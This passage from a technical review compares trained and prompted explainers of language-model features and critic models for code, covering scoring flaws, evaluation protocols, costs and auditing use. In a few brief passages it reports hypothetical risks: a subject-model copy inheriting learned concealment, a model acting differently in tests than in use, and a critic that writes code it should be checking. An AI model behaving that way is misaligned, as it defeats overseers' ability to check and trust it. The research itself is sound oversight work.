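r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

Here η² is the share of the variance in true activations that comes from differences between the excerpts' averages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. To get r_w, researchers subtract each excerpt's average true activation from its true activations, do the same for the predictions, and correlate the results. This measures whether the description picks out the right tokens within an excerpt. The correlation r_b is between the true and predicted excerpt averages, weighted by excerpt length, and measures whether the description picks out the right excerpts.

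Suppose r_w is 0.2, η is 0.3, η̂ is 0.5 and r_b is 0.9. The first part of the score is 0.2 × 0.954 × 0.866, or about 0.165, and the second is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.135. They add up to about 0.30, and nearly half of that comes from telling excerpts apart.

Suppose another explainer writes a description that names only a topic, and the simulator predicts the same activation for every token of an excerpt on that topic. All the variation in the predictions is between excerpts, so η̂ is 1 and the first part of the score is zero. If the topic matches the active excerpts perfectly, r_b is 1 and the score is 0.3. The two descriptions tie, although only the first description contains any information about which words activate the neuron.

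The same effect appeared in a real comparison, where Jev, the commercial model that picks from fixed answers, outscored GPT-4 as a simulator by 0.037. Of that lead, 0.027 came from telling excerpts apart and 0.010 from telling tokens apart within excerpts. GPT-4 was very slightly ahead on rank correlation, which ignores the size of the activations. On ordinary web text cut at random points, Jev scored 0.331 with a different set of descriptions, and 0.285 of that came from telling tokens apart within excerpts. How much each part contributes therefore depends heavily on the test data.

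A description that names the right subject should earn some credit for telling excerpts apart. But a trained explainer that had learned to name topics could beat a prompted one on OpenAI's kind of test while doing worse at finding the right words. Reporting separate scores for telling excerpts apart and finding the right words would reveal this for each explainer, without extra simulations.

### Whether the rankings are wrong

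A flawed test can still rank things correctly, and Chen found no sign that the flaw had damaged the rankings. On 49 features, Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's stored excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on text cut at random points. Scores were lower on the new text for 44 features, but a further experiment traced most of that drop to the new excerpts being longer, rather than to the position of the peak.

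This is weak reassurance because the method was not sensitive enough. When Chen planted a position cue in half the features, the test for a damaged ranking did not detect it in any of the 200 trials. Published rankings have not yet been shown to be either right or wrong.

In the same data, Neuronpedia's descriptions by GPT-4o-mini scored 0.098 higher than those by the older GPT-3.5-turbo on the stored excerpts, and had the higher score on 32 of 49 features (p = 0.044). On the randomly cut text, the lead was 0.062, with the higher score on 30 of 49 features (p = 0.15). Only the difference on the stored excerpts is significant at the 0.05 level.

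### Which features to test on

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the standard procedure on language models that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of Pythia models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of similar size. They then trained SAEs on the random models' internal states and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe and score 100 features from each SAE.

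In the largest model, fuzzing scores for features of the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest model, features of the random versions scored lower than those of the trained version. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's usual input vector, and scores fell to near chance.

A random network can have describable features because its input already has structure. Every occurrence of a word enters the network as the same vector, and random layers preserve much of that pattern, so an SAE can find a feature for the word. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. Features of the random models tended to respond to one token or a handful, while features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. The researchers conclude only that a high average score doesn't prove that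 SAEs find something of value in trained models.

A feature that fires on a single word is easy to describe, and a good prompted model and a trained one will probably both get it right. If such features make up most of the test set, the two explainers will nearly tie, even if one is better on harder features. Grouping the features by how many different tokens activate them, and comparing the explainers within each group, would show whether training helps on the harder ones.

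Averaging scores over features can also hide differences in how often the features fire. Zhang and Wang found that in SAEs with thousands of features, the ten that fire most often account for a median of 7.8% of all activation on an input, and for more than 30% in some SAEs. The features that contribute most were also harder to interpret. A plain average weights these features the same as ones that almost never fire, so an explainer could score higher on average and still do worse on the features that users of the SAE see most often.

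### Asking people

People are the obvious independent judges, but testing descriptions well with them is expensive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studied neurons in two image classifiers. Earlier studies had mostly shown raters the pictures that activate a neuron most and asked whether the description fits, which can't reveal that a description is too broad. The researchers wanted to measure the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept across all 50,000 pictures in a dataset. With three raters per picture at 0.4 cents a rating, that would cost $600 per description.

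Rater errors are as much of a problem as the price. In a trial, raters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk were wrong 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 pictures and one rater checks each picture, the raters would correctly mark about 44 of the 50 and wrongly mark about 6,500 others.

Oikarinen and colleagues cut the cost to 72 cents per description. They used importance sampling to choose 90 pictures, guided by SigLIP, a model that judges how well a caption matches a picture. They then combined two raters' answers using Bayes' rule. Suppose that only 1% of pictures contain the concept and that both raters say it is present. The probability that they are right is

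(0.01 × 0.87²) / (0.01 × 0.87² + 0.99 × 0.13²) ≈ 0.31

If SigLIP's initial probability estimate had been 50%, the same two answers would have raised it to 98%. Starting from SigLIP's estimates reduced the number of ratings needed by about a factor of five.

The team compared five methods on 100 neurons from each classifier. The best was a one-concept version of Linear Explanations, an earlier method by two of the researchers that picks concepts from a fixed list. Two methods built on prompted language models did no better than the simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompted methods use only the strongest activations and their descriptions vary more in quality.

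But the winning method also used SigLIP to choose its descriptions. When the researchers started from a flat 1% instead of SigLIP's estimates, its lead over the runner-up shrank from 0.052 to 0.028 on one classifier and from 0.029 to 0.021 on the other. The smaller leads are only a little larger than their standard errors, if one ignores that the methods described the same neurons. Linear Explanations may well be the best of the five, but the case shows how an evaluation can favour a method that uses the same model, even when people nominally decide the result.

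The same method came first in both automated scoring and human ratings, but the rest of the order was less stable than the researchers say. On one classifier, a method that came fourth of five in automated scoring came second in the human ratings when the flat 1% was the starting point.

The study also happens to compare a specialised explainer with general models. In the automated round, MILAN, a captioning model trained on people's descriptions, scored 0.092 on one classifier and 0.019 on the other. The two methods built on prompted models scored between 0.10 and 0.15. MILAN was several years older and poorly suited to the second classifier, because it expects activations for each region of a picture. The result is weak evidence about training itself, but it does show that a specialised explainer can fall behind when general models improve and nobody retrains it.

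Nobody has run a study of this size on language-model features with people as judges. Reading an excerpt takes longer than looking at a picture, and few people recruited online could judge a description that involves, say, DNA sequences.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

The reporting checklist in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* includes the body of text, how researchers chose the excerpts, the number of draws, the explainer, and at least one measure of stability. It leaves out the number of descriptions each explainer wrote per feature and the model that scored them, both of which are essential for comparing explainers. A fuller procedure would have six steps.

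1. Both explainers describe the same features, which the researchers draw at random beforehand.
2. The researchers use separate excerpts for writing descriptions, choosing among them and testing the winner. They cut the test excerpts at random points and include text that nearly fits.
3. Both explainers get the same number of attempts, and the same model picks the best one.
4. The scorer is neither of the explainers, did not learn from either one's descriptions, and did not help to choose the training data. A second scorer from another developer repeats the test.
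5. The researchers shuffle each explainer's descriptions among the features and score them again.
6. They compare the explainers feature by feature, over several draws of test excerpts.

Fresh excerpts matter because choosing among descriptions is unreliable. Most of the features in Chen's set had two descriptions. When Chen split a feature's test excerpts into two halves, the best description differed between the halves in a quarter to a third of cases. A description that wins on a small sample has partly been lucky, and the only way to find out how much is to test it on new text. Omitting the special token that marks the beginning of a text can spoil this test. Chen's recomputed activations had a median correlation of 0.98 with Neuronpedia's when the token was included, but only 0.08 when it was left out.

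An explainer can score higher than another just because it gets more attempts. Suppose two explainers are equally skilled, and the scores of their drafts for a given neuron follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the best of three drafts will score about 0.08 above the mean, and the best of 25 about 0.20 above it, so the explainer with 25 attempts will score about 0.11 higher. Transluce's comparison with a human expert had this imbalance.

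Shuffling descriptions among features shows how much of a score comes from wording that would suit almost any feature. On the randomly cut text, Jev's average fell from 0.331 to 0.013 after shuffling, so nearly all of it depended on having the right description. The small model that Chen trained kept 31% of its score. The control needs to be run separately for each explainer. If a trained explainer's shuffled descriptions scored 0.05 and a prompted one's scored 0.01, 0.04 of any lead the trained explainer had would come from generic wording.

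The last step determines how many features a study needs. If s is the standard deviation of scores across features, ρ is the correlation between the two explainers' scores for the same feature, and n is the number of features, the standard error of the average gap is

s × √(2(1 − ρ) / n)

With s at 0.2 and ρ at 0.5, close to the figures for Pythia and Apertus, 100 features give a standard error of 0.02. A gap of 0.04 would be just large enough to be significant, and detecting a gap of 0.02 would take 400 features. *SAGE* used ten features per layer, which gives a standard error of 0.06, so differences between single layers in that study could easily be noise. Its average over 120 features is much more reliable.

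The table applies the second, third and fourth steps to the main published comparisons. All of them meet the first.

| Comparison | Fresh test text | Equal attempts | Independent scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues: fine-tuned explainer and human expert | Yes | No, 25 against about 3 | In the second test only, with a model from the same family |
| Choi and colleagues: fine-tuned and untuned GPT-4o-mini | No, the text used to choose drafts | Yes | No |
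| Li and colleagues: trained and untrained Llama | Yes, the explainers read no excerpts | No, 1 against 5 | No |
| Meng and colleagues: trained and untrained Gemma | No test text, only reference descriptions | Yes | No |
| He and colleagues: trained explainer and GPT-5 or Claude | Yes | Yes | Not for the generation score, which resembles the training reward |
| Chen: GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo | Yes, on the randomly cut text | Yes | Yes, as far as Jev's secret training data allow |

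Li and colleagues gave the untrained model more attempts, so the failures don't all favour the trained explainer. The lack of an independent scorer is more serious, because it affects nearly every comparison in which training is supposed to have helped and always favours the trained explainer.

Significance tests are also patchy, and He and colleagues published them for only one layer. Their experiment with human annotators comes closest to a fair comparison between a specialised explainer and strong general models, but the specialised explainer's lead over Claude was small enough to be due to chance.

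Only Chen's comparison meets all three conditions in the table, and neither of its explainers is specialised. It also tested too few features to show which explainer is better. If GPT-4o-mini really writes the better description for about 61% of features, as it did on the randomly cut text, a study would need roughly 150 features to have an 80% chance of detecting that advantage.

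## Choosing between specialised and general models for oversight

People who check AI systems need descriptions to find the parts of a model that deserve a closer look and to work out what those parts do. Trained explainers outperform strong prompted models only slightly, so the choice between them for either purpose depends more on what inputs each can take, how many units it has to cover and what its training rewarded.

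### Abilities that training creates

The best reason to train a specialised explainer is to do a task that prompted general models can't. Explaining a vector without example texts comes close to being such a task. Untrained models can do it to a limited extent, but they need several attempts with the vector inserted at different strengths, while a trained explainer needs only one. A trained explainer can also describe directions that don't match any single SAE feature. When Meng and colleagues inserted the directions for "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts" together, their explainer wrote "love of coffee". They chose this example, so it doesn't show how often such combinations work. An explainer that reads excerpts would first need texts that activate the combined direction.

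Li and colleagues found a larger effect of training on a task closer to oversight. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". They trained a copy of Qwen to predict whether removing the hint would change the model's answer, and to what. The trained copy was exactly right 83.4% of the time, a trained Llama 58.1% and an untrained Qwen 8.9%. The researchers had balanced the questions so that removing the hint changed the answer in about half of cases, but the untrained Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6%. Someone relying on its predictions would have missed most of the hint's influence.

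This question doesn't require an explainer, though, because anyone who can run the model can delete the hint and ask again, which gives the right answer every time. The trained copy also has to consider one deletion at a time, so it would save little even on a long prompt. The experiment shows that training can create an ability that prompting barely elicits, but the direct test is still better when it is available.

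### What falling prices change

In 2024, cost was a strong argument for using a small trained explainer, but general models have since become much cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The rate is 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches the score and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year.

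Choi and colleagues paid $15,951 in 2024 for the descriptions in their database. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the same descriptions would cost about $90 two years later. If prices fell 4.7-fold a year, they would cost about $720. The slower rate is probably the better guide, because GPT-4o-mini was already cheap and its abilities were no longer new. Both figures are rough, because none of Epoch AI's benchmarks involves describing neurons.

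The table compares the trained explainer with an untrained one that needs three times as many drafts, the largest saving that training seems to have achieved. The comparison assumes the cost of scoring hasn't changed, since the same simulator would need the same number of GPU hours.

| | Trained explainer | Untrained explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, 2024 prices | $16,000 | $48,000 |
| Writing, two years later | $90 to $720 | $280 to $2,200 |
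| Scoring | $5,200 | $15,500 |

In 2024, training a specialised explainer would have saved about $32,000 on writing descriptions. Two years later, it would save less than $1,500 on writing, and most of the remaining benefit would come from having fewer drafts to score. Saving about $10,000 on scoring is still worthwhile, but a laboratory would rarely choose how to label a whole model on that basis.

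Falling prices also help trained explainers, because a better small model is a better starting point for the next explainer. But someone has to do the retraining, whereas a prompted explainer improves when its user switches to a newer model. Without retraining, a trained explainer keeps its old quality, as MILAN did when newer methods overtook it.

Open weights do not strongly favour specialised models, because many general models have them too. A team that cares about reproducibility can use Transluce's explainer or prompt an open-weight general model. Other researchers can rerun either one and check its output, whereas a company can change or withdraw a commercial model.

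### What trained explainers learn from

Nearly all trained explainers were first trained to imitate prompted ones, so agreement between a trained explainer and the model that supplied its training data is poor evidence that either is right. Meng and colleagues warn that their explainer may inherit errors from the model it learned from, and that nobody should treat its descriptions as verified without independent checks.

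Training on measured activations can remove some of these errors without human raters. After imitation training alone, He and colleagues' explainer described one feature in Llama-3.1-8B as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from this description strongly activated the feature. After one round of training on activations, the description mentioned shipbuilding, ship classes and their fates, and 80% of the texts strongly activated the feature. After a second round, it specified Royal Navy ships, including cancelled ones, and all of the texts did. The researchers chose this example too, but the average scores also rose in each round.

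The training reward covers only the text that activates a feature, while an overseer often cares more about what the feature makes the model do. He et al. tested their explainer at five depths in Gemma-2-9B. At the deepest, 90% of the way through the model, the input score was above 80% but the output score was at its lowest. Prompted explainers may also struggle at that depth, so this result is not in itself evidence against training explainers.

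Optimising any score can also produce descriptions that get high marks from the scoring model but confuse people, like the non-words in some of Arora and colleagues' winning descriptions. This isn't inevitable, as a test with human annotators by He and colleagues showed. A team that trains an explainer should keep at least one test with human annotators out of the training, preferably one in which people have to use the descriptions.

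Using a copy of the subject model as its explainer carries a further risk, because if the subject model has learned to conceal something, the copy may have too. He et al. start from the instruction-tuned version of the subject model, whose internal vectors have the right size, and Li et al. got some of their best results from copies and close relatives of the subject model. Li et al. add that a model that better understands its own workings could become better at behaving one way in tests and another in use. Both risks are hypothetical. An explainer from another developer would avoid the shared training history, though it might read the vectors less accurately.

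### Trained and prompted critics

Researchers have also compared specialised models with prompted general models at finding errors in code, where the right answer is easier to establish and companies use the results every day.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a question and an answer and points out mistakes in the answer. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A second model learned to predict the rankings, and its predictions served as the reward for training CriticGPT.

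The baseline was ChatGPT, prompted to write critiques. ChatGPT and CriticGPT were built from the same partly trained model, so this comparison is better controlled than most comparisons between explainers. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs. By a rough extrapolation, a prompted model would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many.

That estimate is biased in CriticGPT's favour, because most of its training data also consisted of inserted bugs. CriticGPT could be less thorough than ChatGPT on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, unless CriticGPT also searched over many possible critiques. However, ChatGPT had received more training overall, and CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

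OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring bugs. The paper's abstract gives the same percentage for a comparison of model and human critiques, so the figure is not a reliable measure of how much CriticGPT's training improved its critiques.

The researchers also had ChatGPT write many candidate critiques and used CriticGPT's reward model to choose among them. This made ChatGPT's critiques more thorough, but they never became as precise as CriticGPT's best ones. Better selection didn't make up for ChatGPT's lack of training in writing critiques, which is consistent with what Choi and colleagues found when they used a simulator to judge explanations.

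Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse. The researchers suspect that contractors agreed less about which critique was best when they had no known bug to look for. Measured activations play a similar role for explainers to the one inserted bugs play for critics, because they give training a reference that doesn't depend on a rater's taste.

General models have since improved enormously, and OpenAI repeated the comparison with one of them. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge reviews of recent changes to popular open-source programs. With an ordinary prompt and only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole program and run code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Dedicated training improved the results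 further.

In a talk called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that the trained reviewer reached much higher precision than GPT-5. OpenAI also trained the same model, GPT-5-Codex, to write code, so some of the gain may come from that training.

False alarms matter because somebody has to check each comment. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

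If a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 15, a reviewer that is right half the time saves its users an average of 30 − 10 − 7.5 = 12.5 minutes per comment. One that is right 30% of the time loses its users an average of 2.5 minutes per comment, however many real bugs it finds.

Checking can take far longer than 10 minutes. In her talk, Trębacz recalls dismissing a comment on her own code and finding after an hour of work that the reviewer was right. Raters who spend a minute on a feature description could easily dismiss a correct one in the same way.

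*Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trained small critics to advise coding agents. Without this training, Qwen3-8B followed the required format in only 43.4% of its outputs. After training, the critic typically identified the kind of failure an agent was stuck in and suggested a different approach without writing the code itself.

When Claude Opus 4.6 was prompted to give detailed advice, it wrote code for the agent. In 23 of 50 tasks, the agent copied more than 30% of the lines in its final answer directly from Claude. This matters for oversight because a critic that has written part of an answer can no longer check that part independently. A different prompt might have prevented the copying.

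The advantage of training therefore lasted into 2025 and 2026. With strong general models, the clearest benefit of training is fewer false alarms, since GPT-5 can already find serious bugs without it. GPT-5 also did better when it had access to the whole program, much as a prompted explainer does better when it can run tests.

OpenAI no longer uses a separate specialised model to review code. The model that writes the code is also trained to review it, so it may miss the same kinds of mistakes in review that it makes when writing. Authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on fully AI-written changes, compared with 53% for changes by people. Trębacz and colleagues take this to mean that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. The difference is small and could reflect the kinds of change involved, but a lower rate on AI-written code is also what one would expect if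 a model were worse at spotting its own mistakes. When the researchers gave the reviewer less time to reason, its performance also fell faster on AI-written code.

### Descriptions in real investigations

By October 2025, the code reviewer was checking more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI, and authors acted on about half of its comments. There is less evidence that feature descriptions help people, and most of it comes from the developers of the tools.

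Choi and colleagues report that users of Transluce's interface, which displays neuron descriptions, traced known failures of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to previously unknown misleading associations inside the model. This result is more useful than a high simulation score. But it comes from pilot experiments, and the account doesn't compare these users with people who worked without descriptions.

The pilot also showed that even when the descriptions are good, a model has so many that users need help finding the relevant ones. The interface included an AI assistant that sorted neurons into groups, but the groups were sometimes uninformative.

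The best evidence that trained explainer models help with an audit comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' test with auditing agents, although the descriptions in that test cover whole internal states, not single features. In Arora and colleagues' experiment with harmful advice about pills, the neurons' label was misleading, so the analysis of which neurons contributed to the answer was more useful than the description.

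Li and colleagues see the same limit in their own explainers. They write that trained descriptions give fast access to a model's internals but "must always be validated against more rigorous techniques in high-stakes scenarios". Such techniques include changing an activation and measuring the effect on the output. They worry that people will build oversight around the descriptions alone and trust a model too much. OpenAI's experience with code review suggests this concern is realistic. Trębacz says developers have already begun to rely on the reviewer as proof that their code is safe.

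### Labelling a whole model

A small trained explainer is usually the better choice for describing every unit, particularly if the team will score several drafts per unit, because it needs fewer drafts and can run on the team's own machines. A laboratory that keeps training new SAEs on the same layer can also reuse an explainer that reads vectors. But if the team wants only one unscored description per SAE feature, training an explainer may not be worthwhile, since a prompted open model can describe a million features for about $200.

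A collection of labelled features is mainly useful for search, and searching for something rare produces many false alarms. Suppose that a model has a million features and that 100 of them concern deception. An explainer labels 90 of these correctly and wrongly gives a similar label to one in a thousand of the rest. A search for "deception" then returns about 1,090 features, and more than 90% of them are wrong, even though the explainer labels about 99.9% of all features correctly.

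A general model can then check the results. At 8 cents a turn, the rate implied by 2024 prices for a strong model, an agent that uses five turns per feature would cost about $440 to check 1,090 features and $400,000 to check all one million. This approach makes sense as long as the first pass seldom misses a relevant feature, because the agent checks only the features that the first pass finds.

The team should therefore also check a random sample of all the labels. If it checks 400, the standard error of the estimated error rate is at most 2.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to judge the general quality of the labels. But the sample would probably contain none of the 100 deception features. To find out how many of those the search misses, the team would need another way to find them, such as running the model on deceptive text and recording which features activate.

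### Investigating one suspicious feature

For a single feature, the best choice is a strong general model that can propose experiments and revise its answer, because the ability to run tests matters much more than the price of each description. A trained explainer, if one exists for the subject model, can supply a first guess.

One of He and colleagues' examples shows how specialised and general models could work together. GPT-5 had described a feature of Llama-3.1-8B as responding to third-person verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence with several such verbs, about an analyst who checks figures and signs a report, produced zero activation. The trained explainer described the feature as responding to film titles that contain the word "Hates". A text with three such titles raised the activation to 12.4, about four times the highest value previously recorded.

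The trained explainer clearly made the better guess, but GPT-5 had not been able to test its own, which a single test sentence would have ruled out. The trained explainer's description also needs more testing, because the text that activated the feature contained both the word "Hates" and film titles. An investigator would want to try an ordinary sentence such as "she hates Mondays", a film title without the word, and a capitalised "Hates" outside a title. A general model can write these texts, read the activations and revise the description. At 8 cents a turn, fifty turns would cost $4.

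A description that passes all these tests still covers only when the feature fires. If the investigator suspects that the feature contributes to harmful behaviour, the next step is to run the subject model on the relevant task with the feature switched off, and then with it amplified. If the behaviour doesn't change, even an alarming description is no reason to blame the feature.

### Starting on a new subject model

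A team studying a new model should begin with a prompted explainer that reads excerpts. It works as soon as the team has recorded some activations, and it needs no training data or matching simulator. It also suits outside evaluators, who may be allowed to record activations but not to fine-tune a copy of the model.

An explainer trained for a closely related model is also worth trying. Li and colleagues' results with Llama-3-8B suggest that such a model can explain the target as well as a copy of the target can, and an adapter can compensate for larger differences between models in the same family. Before relying on such an explainer, with or without an adapter, the team should compare its descriptions with the prompted model's on a few hundred units and use measured activations to decide between them where they disagree.

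Training a new explainer makes sense once the team knows that it will describe many more units. Training explainers for all 32 layers of a model like Llama-3.1-8B would cost only about $570 in computing, assuming ten GPU hours per layer (roughly what He and colleagues needed for their smaller models) and the hourly rate that Choi and colleagues paid. Getting good training descriptions is harder, and Meng and colleagues say their own filtered set took a lot of computation to produce.

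The team would also have to repeat at least some of the work when a new version of the subject model replaces the old one, though the old explainer may still work if the new version's internal states are similar enough. Meng and colleagues trained each of their explainers only once, so how much quality varies between training runs is unknown. The team would therefore need to compare each new explainer with a prompted model before using it.
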